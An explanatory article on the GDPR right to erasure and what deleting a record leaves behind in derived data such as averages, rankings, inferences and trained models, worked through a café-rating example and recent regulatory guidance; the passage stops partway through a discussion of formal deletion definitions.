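# The right to erasure and derived data in AI systems

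## What deleting a record leaves behind

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, is a person's legal right to make an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. Its best-known form is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. The EU's Court of Justice had established a narrower version in 2014, when it ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain links about them from search results (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, 2026). The GDPR extended the right to every organisation that handles personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person.

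In law, the person who requests erasure is the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it must answer the request, normally within a month. Recipients are those the controller has passed the data to, such as an advertising partner or another website. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* explains that the controller must tell each recipient about an erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must name the recipients if the person asks. A request needs one of six grounds, such as the person withdrawing consent or the controller no longer needing the data. The controller can refuse under five exceptions, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, and the defence of legal claims.

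### A café with ten ratings

Most of the difficulty comes from what organisations do with data between collecting and deleting it. Suppose Dana, a user of a review site, gave a café one star out of five. Of the nine other people who rated the café, six gave it five stars and three gave it four. The mean is (1 + 6×5 + 3×4) ÷ 10 = 43 ÷ 10 = 4.3. A rival café has a mean of 4.5. Dana now asks the site to erase everything it holds about them.

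Dana's rating and the text of Dana's review are base records, data that the site stores as it collected them. Derived data is anything the site computes from base records, and this site computes a good deal:

- The mean of 4.3 is an aggregate, a figure computed over many people.
- The city ranking lists cafés by their means, so the rival stands higher.
- A recommendation model suggests places to each user. It is a trained model: a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted bit by bit to fit past ratings, Dana's included.
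- An AI assistant answers questions about where to eat with short summaries of reviews. It finds the relevant reviews through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.
- A log shows which ratings went into each score, so that staff can answer café owners who complain.

Deleting Dana's row from the ratings table does not necessarily change any of this. Some systems recompute an average every time a page loads, but many store the result for speed, and few retrain a model because one row was deleted. Soon after the GDPR took effect, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2018) told database researchers in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* that deletion must be "both permanent and deep", so that its effects spread through everything that depends on the deleted data. They also pointed out that production systems usually lack a strong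 record of these dependencies. The review site is better placed than most because it has a log.

### Copies, inferences and lasting results

The most obvious thing a deleted record leaves behind is a copy of its content in another object. Suppose that in March the assistant wrote a summary of the café's reviews, saying that the café was popular but one visitor waited forty minutes for cold eggs. The wait and the cold eggs come from Dana's review. When the site deletes that review in June, both details remain in the summary.

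*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, reports that the most common way for an agent to "forget" is to lower a record's weight over time, which leaves the record in place and retrievable with the right query. Another design lets users delete a stored memory themselves, but this does not remove summaries or embeddings made from that memory. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests what persists in agents after deletion. In one of its set-ups, the "summary" is the text of the source records joined end to end, so deleting a source record leaves its full text in the summary. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that in one common type of vector database, embeddings that the system has only marked as deleted can still be reconstructed.

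Inference is subtler because it can reveal a deleted record even when no copy exists. Suppose the site deletes Dana's rating but still shows the stored mean, 4.3 from ten ratings. Ten ratings with that mean add up to 43, and the nine left on the page add up to 42, so the missing rating was a 1. Recomputing the mean, which is now 4.7 from nine ratings, hides Dana's rating from later visitors, but anyone who saved the earlier page can still do the subtraction. The subtraction doesn't show whose rating it was, but a friend who noticed Dana's profile vanish on the same day can work that out.

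Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, distinguish three kinds of deletion that are often conflated. Logical deletion removes a value from query results. Physical deletion removes its bytes from storage, often some time later. Semantic deletion limits what anyone can still infer about the value. In their example, a company deletes one employee's salary band, B4, from a table of five employees. The row still gives the employee's level, L4. Every other L4 employee in the table is in band B4, and the company's pay ladder ties each level to a narrow range of pay. Anyone can therefore infer the deleted band, however thoroughly the database has overwritten the bytes.

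Hiding more fields to protect a deleted value can also reveal something about that value. Suppose that team and job title predict pay only from band B3 upwards. If the company blanks out team and title to protect the salary, an observer who sees those blanks can guess that the missing salary was B3 or higher. The recomputed café mean is a smaller example, since the change from 4.3 to 4.7 allows the subtraction. Chakraborty and colleagues found that existing deletion systems mostly control the data that stays visible, and hardly any control what an observer can learn from the act of deletion.

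Deletion can also leave lasting results, which are effects that people still live with after the fact itself is gone. Without Dana's rating, the café's mean is 42 ÷ 9, or about 4.67, which would put it above its rival. Suppose the site deletes all the ratings and means and keeps only the order of the ranking. Nobody can work out Dana's opinion from a list of names, but the café still ranks below its rival and presumably loses some customers as a result. This matters to the café's owner, though it may not matter to Dana.

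The recommendation model raises the same issue on a larger scale, because Dana's rating slightly changed parameters that shape suggestions to every other user. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes erasure, which removes or blocks access to stored data such as rows, files and caches, from unlearning, which aims to remove or limit the influence of particular data on a model's parameters and outputs. A controller can complete erasure without having started unlearning.

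These categories overlap, and which one an object belongs to depends on what else an observer can see. If the other nine ratings stay on the page, even the order of the ranking is a clue to the deleted rating, since only a missing 1 or 2 could have pulled the café below 4.5. The distinction is still useful because each category needs a different repair. The site can find and delete a copy. Deleting more data may help prevent an inference or may make things worse. The frozen ranking contains nothing of Dana's to delete, so the site has to recompute it. Whether European law requires the site to do so depends on whether the ranking counts as Dana's personal data.

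### When the record itself survives

All of this assumes that the site did delete the base record. Often controllers fail at that step.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (February 2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. During 2025, 32 regulators examined how controllers handle erasure, nine through formal investigations and 23 through fact-finding. They contacted 7,943 controllers and 764 answered, more than half of them public bodies. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated overall compliance "average", and a few rated it "high".

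That verdict is probably generous. The questionnaire was voluntary for many controllers, and the EDPB lists the lack of any procedure for erasure requests and the fear of an investigation among the likely reasons for not answering. Most of those who did answer had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so they were describing untested arrangements.

The regulators found seven recurring problems: missing or outdated procedures, poor staff training, too little information for people requesting erasure, misuse of the exceptions, confusion over how long to keep data, difficulties with backups, and weak anonymisation used in place of deletion. Seventeen regulators reported a lack of proper procedures. Some controllers could not locate all the data they held on a person, and one assumed that emails were out of scope by default. Others let people delete an account or app but kept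 the data behind it and considered the request fulfilled.

A case before the Court of Justice concerns that last mistake in a paper record. A man asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal records, and the diocese struck out his entry but left it legible. Rijo (2026), in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase...*, reports that Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the court, concluded on 1 October 2026 that this is not erasure. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who had only just begun to deliberate.

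Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, which might take a month or far longer. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is sometimes unwise, because a controller needs an intact copy to recover from an attack. In that case, it expects the controller to keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. If the review site restores last month's backup after a crash and has no such list, Dana's one-star rating comes back and the mean includes it again. Another option is to destroy the key to an encrypted backup, which is known as cryptographic erasure.

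The law does not cover data that nobody can link to a person, so a controller that truly anonymises a record can fairly claim to have dealt with it. Several regulators found controllers doing much less, such as masking part of a field or swapping a name for a code, for example by replacing "Dana" with "user 8812" above the same review. Sun and colleagues describe a Danish taxi company that anonymised nine million ride records but kept enough other data to reconstruct them. The Danish regulator proposed a fine of 1.2 million kroner.

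One audit connected with the 2025 exercise concerned EXTIA, a French engineering consultancy that received 265 erasure requests in 2024, mostly from job candidates. The French regulator, the CNIL, fined the company €300,000 and found that it had ignored or mishandled more than three quarters of the requests (*Failure to respect the rights of individuals*, 2026). EXTIA left only 12 entirely unprocessed, but in 166 cases it never told the person what it had done. EXTIA objected that it had deleted many candidates' data automatically, and the CNIL replied that this did not excuse it from telling them.

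The study by Sun and colleagues looks at failures across the whole of Europe. From a public collection of 4,206 GDPR enforcement decisions, covering May 2018 to May 2023, they took the 205 that cite Article 17. The lead author read each one and coded the reasons for the failure. Her two co-authors, one of them a legal scholar, independently coded a random tenth and found no meaningful disagreement. Some of the commonest or most telling categories were:

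| What went wrong | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The controller misjudged an exemption, in the GDPR or another law | 78 |
| The controller never responded | 54 |
| The controller responded after more than 30 days | 25 |
| The controller falsely reported that it had erased the data | 17 |
| The systems did not support deletion properly | 15 |
| The deletion did not reach every system or outside processor | 5 |

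Technology may be a larger part of the problem than it appears from the table, because enforcement decisions mostly begin with something a person can see. Sun and colleagues note that failures of communication and policy are easier to catch than failures in storage. Dana would notice an unanswered email but has no way of noticing a rating that is still in a cache. The 17 false confirmations are therefore the most worrying entry, since most people who get such a message have no reason to look further.

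The authors then compared their categories with the 40 decisions of the following year. All 40 fitted an existing category, and 32 closely matched an earlier case. Controllers, in other words, go on making mistakes that regulators have already penalised. Behind many of them Sun and colleagues see six long-standing habits of software design that served their original purpose well and now get in the way of erasure:

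- using personal data, such as a phone number, as the key that holds a database together;
- anonymising data instead of deleting it;
- storing data without tags that show whom it concerns;
- deleting too shallowly, or passing the request on further than the law allows;
- keeping logs without limits;
- demanding more proof of identity for deletion than for opening an account.

Researchers examined Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of the kind a review site might run, to see what a deletion removes in practice. Its delete command only marks a document as deleted, and the content stays in the index until a later clean-up merges the files. Copies can also remain in caches, in the log of recent changes, in event logs and in snapshots, which are full backups with no expiry date and no command for removing a single item.

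Sun and colleagues wrote about 450 lines of code to clear all of these places. The script forces the merge, empties the caches, flushes the log of changes, and edits the event logs. It also restores each snapshot on a separate server, deletes the data there, and takes a new snapshot. On a collection of 36 million documents, this took about 24 minutes, nearly all of it for the snapshot, and searches ran at roughly half speed for a few seconds. Thorough deletion of base records is therefore quick and causes little disruption in at least one system. But if the review site had copied the café's mean into a ranking table in another database, the script could finish without an error and the café would still be listed below its rival.

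## Deciding which derived data the law covers

After the review site deletes every copy of Dana's rating, it still has to decide whether the law requires it to change the average, the ranking and the model. Article 17 covers "personal data concerning" the person who asks, without distinguishing between data the person supplied and data the controller worked out. Whether the right covers a piece of derived data therefore depends on whether it is Dana's personal data, and most disputes about derived data are over that question.

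### Grounds, exceptions and deadlines

Dana's request first needs one of the six grounds in Article 17, which regulators such as the Data Protection Commission also publish in plain language:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to carry on. An objection to direct marketing succeeds without any such weighing.
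- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- A law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

The ICO's *Right to erasure*, a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, puts particular emphasis on data that organisations collected from children.

Each ground applies to a particular use of the data, so the site has to check the data it holds item by item. When Dana closes the account, the site stops needing the password. It may still need the log that shows which ratings went into each score, in case a café owner complains. If the site keeps the log for its own legitimate interests, Dana can object, and the site then has to show compelling reasons that outweigh Dana's interests.

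Even where a ground for erasure exists, an exception may apply. The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal duties, legal claims, public tasks, public health, and archiving, research or statistics. Each applies only to the extent that the controller needs the data for that purpose. The statistics exception could cover an average rating, but only if erasure would probably make the statistical work impossible or seriously impair it. An average of nine ratings is about as useful as an average of ten, so the site would struggle to rely on this exception against Dana. A medical study that would lose a fifth of its patients would have a better case. If the café's owner had threatened to sue over the review, the exception for legal claims could cover Dana's entry in the log, but it would not justify leaving the review on the public page.

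The site can extend the one-month deadline by two further months if the request is complex or if it has many requests to handle, but it must tell Dana about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. A month is plenty of time to recompute an average but may be too little to find out what a trained model has retained, so a controller that hasn't classified its derived data before the first request arrives will probably miss the deadline.

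### When a statistic relates to a person

The most detailed official guidance on the classification is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July. The EDPB intends it to replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). The EDPB had published no final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts, but the regulators who wrote it enforce the GDPR.

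The EDPB's draft addresses which data is anonymous. The EDPB states that the draft offers no guidance on provisions that may require a controller to erase original data, so it does not explain what Article 17 requires. But the definition of anonymous data still sets the outer limit of the right to erasure, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

The EDPB treats information as personal data if it relates to a natural person and someone can identify that person. If either condition fails, the data is anonymous. Information can relate to a person by its content, purpose or effect, a test the Court of Justice used in *Nowak* in 2017. Dana's review relates to Dana by content because it describes what Dana did and thought. The value of a house is a fact about a building, but it relates to the owner by purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. Location data that a taxi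 company collects to plan routes relates to the drivers by effect if it also shows when they take breaks, because the company could then treat drivers differently.

On its face, the café's average describes the café. If one person owns the café and the site uses the average to decide how prominently to list it, the average may well be the owner's personal data, by purpose or effect. The site does not use the average to evaluate or treat Dana in any way, however, so it relates to Dana only if someone can recover information about Dana from it. The EDPB accepts that many techniques can extract facts about single individuals from aggregates that seem to describe only groups. Where such a technique could work, the aggregate may relate to each individual whose information it could extract.

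As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers averages and similar indicators harder to attack than individual records, depending on how much data went into them. An average of ten ratings uses little data, so it may be easier to attack than one based on more ratings.

### Anonymous to whom

The answer to the second question, whether someone can identify the person, can depend on who holds the data. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions,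 objected.

The Court held that a personal opinion inherently relates to its author, so Dana's review relates to Dana. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who holds it. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that identifiability depends on the recipient's position, while the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify any of them.

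Suppose the review site sends coded ratings to an analytics firm. Under the draft, if the firm works on the site's instructions, the EDPB would judge the ratings from the site's perspective, and they are personal data for both. If the firm decides for itself what to do with the ratings, the EDPB would judge them from the firm's perspective, and they may be anonymous for the firm. Inside Privacy calls the first rule striking because *EDPS v SRB* itself concerned a firm working on instructions, although the Court could not take this into account. The issue may therefore return to court.

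The Court did not decide whose perspective governs an erasure request. The draft implies that the site's own perspective governs what the site must do. The EDPB writes that a controller that makes data anonymous for a recipient, but can still identify people itself, keeps all its GDPR obligations for that data. So the site cannot refuse Dana's request on the ground that its visitors don't know who Dana is.

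Data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone from it is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. In judging this, the holder considers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including help from a third party. Under the draft, it would be a weak argument for a review site to say that nobody would bother to work out one person's opinion of a café, because the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change. A ban on copying pages in the site's terms of use would also do little on its own, because the EDPB distinguishes a contractual ban from a legal prohibition and accepts the contract only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, so an average that is anonymous today may not stay that way.

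The European Commission tried to put a narrower test into the GDPR itself. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, data would not have been personal for an organisation merely because another organisation, or a later recipient of the data, could identify the person. The EDPB disagrees about later recipients. It considers data indirectly personal for the holder too if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the person. The Commission's version would give companies certainty, since they could classify their data by looking only at their own capabilities. But Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, told legislators that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

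So far the objection has prevailed. The Council, where the member states sit, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition, adding only standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by early December. Dana's request therefore falls under the existing definition.

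### The with-and-without test

To find out whether a dataset is anonymous, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to a record of the same person in another dataset.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

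Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails any of them needs further analysis, particularly of whether the failure lets anyone single out a person. The controller can apply the criteria separately to each likely holder of the data, or ignore the differences between holders, which is simpler and stricter.

Ratings can often be linked to a person even after names are removed. The draft cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), which examined the film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers that the company had published without names. Someone who knew only a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that subscriber's record, and Narayanan and Shmatikov identified some users by comparing the data with public reviews on another site. A table of café ratings that replaces "Dana" with "user 8812" is open to the same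 attack.

An average contains no individual records, so whether it is personal data depends mainly on the No Inference criterion. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests and if it depends on the data in question, so that nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, the statement "Green is a popular colour" lets someone guess that Connor likes green. The guess is information about Connor, but someone could make it equally well if nobody had asked him, so the statement is not his personal data. Similarly, when a bank uses data on past loans to predict that a new applicant will default, the prediction does not make that data relate to the applicant.

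According to the EDPB, a controller should ideally determine whether an inference depends on one person's data by tracing how the inference arises. If the process is too opaque for that, the controller can compare two versions of the derived data, one computed with the person's records and one without. Paragraph 71 of the draft describes this test, and a footnote gives it in symbols. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without any records about John Smith, and A the process that turns either into the data the controller keeps or publishes. An observer with some outside knowledge tries to predict a property S of Smith, first from A(D) and then from A(D′). If the prediction works the same way in both cases, it cannot depend on Smith's records, because D′ contains none. If it works only with A(D), then A(D) relates to Smith.

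The draft gives no figure for how different the two predictions have to be. Another footnote specifies a significant change in what the observer believes, one that someone could act on. If the controller has already deleted the original data and cannot make the comparison, it can still try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

An erasure request makes the comparison unusually easy for an average. The stored average of 4.3 is A(D). Once the site deletes Dana's rating, the nine remaining ratings are D′, and their mean, A(D′), is about 4.67.

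### Testing the café's average

Suppose an observer knows only that the café has a mean of 4.3 from ten ratings and that one of them is Dana's. The ratings add up to 43, and the other nine could add up to anything from 38 to 42, so Dana's could be anything from 1 to 5. The observer may guess that Dana liked the café, as most people did. That guess is wrong, but the mean without Dana's rating, 4.67, would have prompted it too. The average therefore does not relate to Dana from this observer's perspective.

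If the other nine ratings are still on the page, the observer can work out by subtraction that Dana gave the café one star. An average computed without Dana's rating would not allow this, so the inference depends on Dana's record. It is specific if the observer knows whose rating is missing. It is also plausibly meaningful, because an owner who knows who left a one-star rating could refuse that person a table. The average is therefore probably Dana's personal data for this observer. In a similar EDPB example, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another report shows that five of them earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. If only some staff can read the second report, the criterion fails only for them.

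A grey area lies between these cases. Suppose an observer knows eight of the nine other ratings but not the ninth, which is four stars. The observer can work out that Dana's rating and the unknown one add up to 5, so Dana could have given 1, 2, 3 or 4 stars, but not 5.

| What the observer has | What the mean of 4.3 reveals | What the mean without Dana reveals | Does the 4.3 relate to Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
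| The mean alone | Dana may have liked the café | The same | No |
| The mean and eight other ratings | Dana did not give five stars | Nothing about Dana's rating | Arguable |
| The mean and all nine other ratings | Dana gave one star | Nothing about Dana's rating | Probably yes |

Some averages reveal something about each person without any outside knowledge. If ten people rate a café out of five and the mean is exactly 5, all ten gave it five stars. The EDPB makes the same point with an "anonymous" staff survey in which everyone took part and no one scored the company above 3. The manager doesn't know who wrote what but knows that every member of the team is critical.

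The site itself is the most important observer for an erasure request. It has the other nine ratings, whatever it shows to visitors. If it follows the EDPB's advice on backups, it also keeps a list of erasure requests, so it knows whose rating is missing. As long as it has both, a stored mean of 4.3 is probably Dana's personal data for the site, which should recompute it. The same applies to the stored ranking if the site can infer from the café's position that the missing rating was low. If the site had deleted all the individual ratings and kept only the mean, the mean would probably no longer be Dana's personal data.

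However, a controller that relied on this test alone would miss a leak that the erasure itself causes. The recomputed mean of 4.67 passes because it contains nothing from Dana, so removing Dana's records does not change it. But it can still help anyone who saved the old page work out the one-star rating. The EDPB recognises that several aggregates from the same source can expose what one alone would not, but its with-and-without comparison examines only one version at a time.

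### Inferences and profiles

The site may have inferred from Dana's reviews that Dana dislikes slow service or is likely to leave the platform within three months. The dispute is over whether a controller's conclusions about someone are that person's data and, if so, which rights apply to those conclusions. Anonymity is rarely the issue, because each inference is about one person.

Two rulings of the Court of Justice support different answers on whether the law covers derived data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about each applicant in that document were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them is accurate, and that an applicant cannot check a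 legal analysis in this way. It also reasoned that extending the right to the analysis would have made data protection law a means of getting access to government documents.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because "any information" includes opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person. It added that a candidate might have the right to have both erased after a certain time. An inference that Dana will soon leave looks much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis, since it assesses Dana and may change how the site treats Dana. The site's method for reaching it, such as a scoring formula, is closer to the legal analysis in *YS*.

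The text of the GDPR also supports including inferences. Article 20, on the right to data portability (taking data to another service), covers only data that the person "has provided" to the controller. Article 17, on the right to erasure, has no such restriction, though the legislators could have included one. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) analysed each right in the GDPR this way and concluded that the right to erasure covers inferred data, while the right to data portability probably does not.

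Their reasons for a broad reading go beyond the law's wording. People usually know what they have told a company but not what the company has concluded from it, and the conclusions are what affect them. If the right covered only raw data, they would learn nothing new. Wachter and Mittelstadt similarly argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law had made inferences "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than the data people supply. Against a broad reading, Custers and Vrabec weigh companies' trade secrets, the freedom to do business and other people's privacy, and they note that it makes the limits of the rights harder to define. Companies fear that outsiders could reverse-engineer their methods from the profiles they produce.

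These objections are stronger against a right to see inferences than against a right to erase them. Deleting the note that Dana may soon leave doesn't reveal how the site predicted it and takes nothing from other users. The company loses the value of its work on that person, but it would have lost most of that value anyway when the person closed the account.

Group profiles are different. In Custers and Vrabec's example, the statement that 55% of teenagers are gamers is not personal data until someone applies it to John, a teenager. Their table of rights does not extend erasure to categories and profiles. It is easy to accept that the review site can keep the finding that people who dislike slow service tend to like bakeries, provided the finding does not identify Dana. Keeping the entry that places Dana in that category is harder to justify, because by their own reasoning the entry is information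 about Dana. The safer course is to delete the entry and keep the category.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

A trained model is harder to classify than a profile, because nobody can read its parameters as statements about Dana. Veale, Binns and Edwards opened the legal debate with *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), which drew on two kinds of attack. In model inversion, someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses the model to recover other facts about them from the training data. In membership inference, someone uses the model's responses to tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set. They argued that a model open to such attacks resembles pseudonymised data, because it names nobody but yields facts about particular people when combined with additional information. The GDPR generally treats pseudonymised data as personal. The argument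 covers only models that someone could realistically attack.

In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg published a discussion paper that reached the opposite conclusion for large language models. Training breaks text into fragments and adjusts billions of parameters to reflect how those fragments tend to follow one another. The authority argued that no parameter stands for Dana and that the model holds no entry someone could look up. The Court had found personal data in unfamiliar forms, such as an internet address or a vehicle number, but those pointed to a particular person or object, and fragments of words do not. A correct statement about a person also doesn't prove that the model stored it, since the model may have produced a likely-sounding sentence that happens to be true. The authority accepted that attacks can sometimes extract training data but thought they often took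 disproportionate effort.

The Hamburg position also has practical advantages. A company that downloads a model does not become responsible for everyone in the training data. People keep their rights over the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model, so Dana could still demand that the assistant stop repeating the review. The controller must also have a legal basis for the training.

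How a model stores information is weak evidence of whether it holds any. A compressed medical record contains no readable sentences, but it is clearly still personal data. If a short prompt reliably makes a model reproduce Dana's review along with Dana's name, the form of storage does not seem to matter.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous but is not always. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The developer has to support the claim with evidence, including tests against known attacks. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates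 a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

The 2026 draft guidelines apply the same scheme to models as to averages. The EDPB describes a model as data that represents correlations between elements of the original information. A model fails the No Inference criterion if a prompt can draw out new information about a particular person and the inference is meaningful.

The UK regulator, the ICO, leans toward the same view. In its guidance on AI and data protection, last substantially revised in 2023, it notes that some kinds of model contain training data by design. For example, a nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar stored examples, so erasing a person's data means deleting their examples. Other models may reveal personal data only under attack. Where a model does contain the data, the ICO says an erasure request may require the organisation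 to retrain the model or delete it. In a 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO noted developers' claims that their models store no personal data and referred them to that guidance.

The case-by-case approach is more convincing because models differ so much in what they retain, but it creates uncertainty for whoever has to answer the request. The review site's recommendation model is an example. Many such models keep a separate list of numbers for each user that represents the user's tastes. Dana's list is a profile of her, and the site should treat it as personal data whatever it decides about the rest of the model. The other parameters describe cafés and are shared by all users, and Dana's influence on them is small. To apply the with-and-without test to them, the site would have to train a second model without Dana's ratings and compare what each model reveals. The site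 could then simply use the second model, so testing a model can take as much work as removing a person's data from it.

Even if the model does contain Dana's data, what the site must do about it is a separate question. The French regulator accepts that retraining can be disproportionate, while US authorities have ordered companies to destroy models.

### California

California, home to many AI companies, defines personal data more broadly than Europe does in some respects but gives a narrower right to delete it. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask a business what inferences it holds about them, including those it generated internally. Custers and Vrabec observe that several US state laws are more explicit about inferred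 data than the GDPR is.

The right to delete, however, covers only personal information that the business has collected "from" the consumer. Dana wrote the review and entered the rating, so both qualify. The site generated the prediction that Dana will soon leave, so on the ordinary reading of the text, Dana can ask to see the prediction but cannot make the site delete it. The European right to data portability has a similar limit, but the right to erasure in Article 17 does not.

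The Act excludes aggregate information, such as an average, that nobody can reasonably link to a consumer. The state's regulations also let a business answer a deletion request by de-identifying or aggregating the data instead of erasing it. In Europe, a controller could reach a similar result by making the data truly anonymous. A mean of 4.3 shown beside the nine other ratings would probably not qualify in either place, because anyone could use them to calculate the missing rating.

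California has addressed AI models in legislation, while Europe relies on regulators' opinions. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment that took effect in January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats. It lists AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" alongside compressed and encrypted files. The legislature thereby in effect rejected the Hamburg argument from the form of storage. The amendment changed the definition of personal information but did not change the right to delete. If the site's assistant can output the text of Dana's review, that right plausibly covers the copy in the model, because the text came from Dana. The right does not cover conclusions that the model draws about Dana. The amendment doesn't specify whether a business has to retrain the model or can comply by blocking the output.

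The Delete Act of 2023 goes further, but only for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. It required the state's privacy agency to build a website where a resident can ask every registered broker at once to delete their data. The site opened to the public in January 2026. Under the Act, brokers must collect the requests at least every 45 days from 1 August 2026 and carry them out. The agency's regulations extend deletion to inferences based wholly or partly on data the broker obtained from third parties. A Californian Dana could therefore make a broker that bought their data delete its inferences about them, but the review site that holds the most data about them could keep its own.

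## Choosing what "erased" should mean

The GDPR gives Dana a right to erasure but does not define erasure. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions, which differ widely in what they require in the café example. The loosest requires only that the site stop showing Dana's rating on the page, while the strictest is impossible to meet because visitors have already read the review. An engineer needs to choose a definition before building a deletion system, and an auditor needs to find out which one a company is using when it confirms that it has erased someone's data.

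Common practice is simpler than any of the formal definitions. Kota reports in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams delete the source data everywhere and exclude the person's data from future training runs, but do not retrain models already trained on it. Under this rule, Dana's data continues to influence the recommendations until the site next trains a model, which could happen within a week or not at all.

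### Logical and physical deletion

The weakest standard is logical deletion, which only hides a record from queries. Physical deletion also removes the record's bytes, and the delay between the two depends on the database. In PostgreSQL, for example, the delete command hides a row, but its bytes stay until a clean-up called VACUUM runs. Some databases designed for fast writing mark the record as deleted with a "tombstone" and remove it when they next merge their files. An operator who promises physical deletion therefore has to know when each clean-up runs.

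For the café, logical deletion means hiding Dana's row, and physical deletion means clearing it from the database, the caches and eventually the backups. After either one, the mean is still 4.3 and the café is still below its rival.

Physical deletion can also miss fragments of the record. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (2011) describes a ticket machine that reads a card number, charges the card, logs the last four digits and then overwrites the number, so those four digits survive in the log. In another version, the customer chooses whether the machine may log the digits, so how much is erased depends on a second, unrelated input. The review site's log of which ratings went into each score creates the same problem, and a programmer who checks only that Dana's row is gone from the ratings table will not notice it.

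### The as-if-never-collected standard

A much more demanding standard requires the system after erasure to look as it would if the person's data had never been in it. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines this standard precisely for any system that collects data, and calls it deletion-compliance. The method comes from cryptography and compares what happened with that hypothetical case. It involves three parties: the data collector (the review site), the person who requests deletion (Dana), and the environment, which is everyone else, including anyone trying to show that the site hasn't complied.

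1. In the real execution, everyone uses the site as they please. Nine people rate the café, Dana rates and reviews it, and visitors read the page. Dana then asks the site to delete everything Dana sent, and the site carries out its deletion procedure.
2. In the ideal execution, the site and the environment are the same, but a silent Dana never contacts the site.
3. At the end of each execution, one records the full contents of the site's memory and everything the environment has seen.
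4. An observer receives the records from one execution and has to tell which it was. The site is deletion-compliant if the probability that the observer answers "real" is almost the same in both cases.

The comparison uses probabilities because the site may make random choices, so two runs with the same users can end differently. The main version of the definition gives the observer unlimited computing power and requires the difference in probabilities to be negligible, while the perfect version requires it to be zero. The condition must hold for every possible environment and requester, so handling only typical users well is not enough.

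The memory half of the test is strict but achievable. After the erasure, the site must hold nine ratings, a mean of 4.67, a ranking with the café above its rival, and a recommendation model that it could have trained without Dana's data. The log must not mention Dana.

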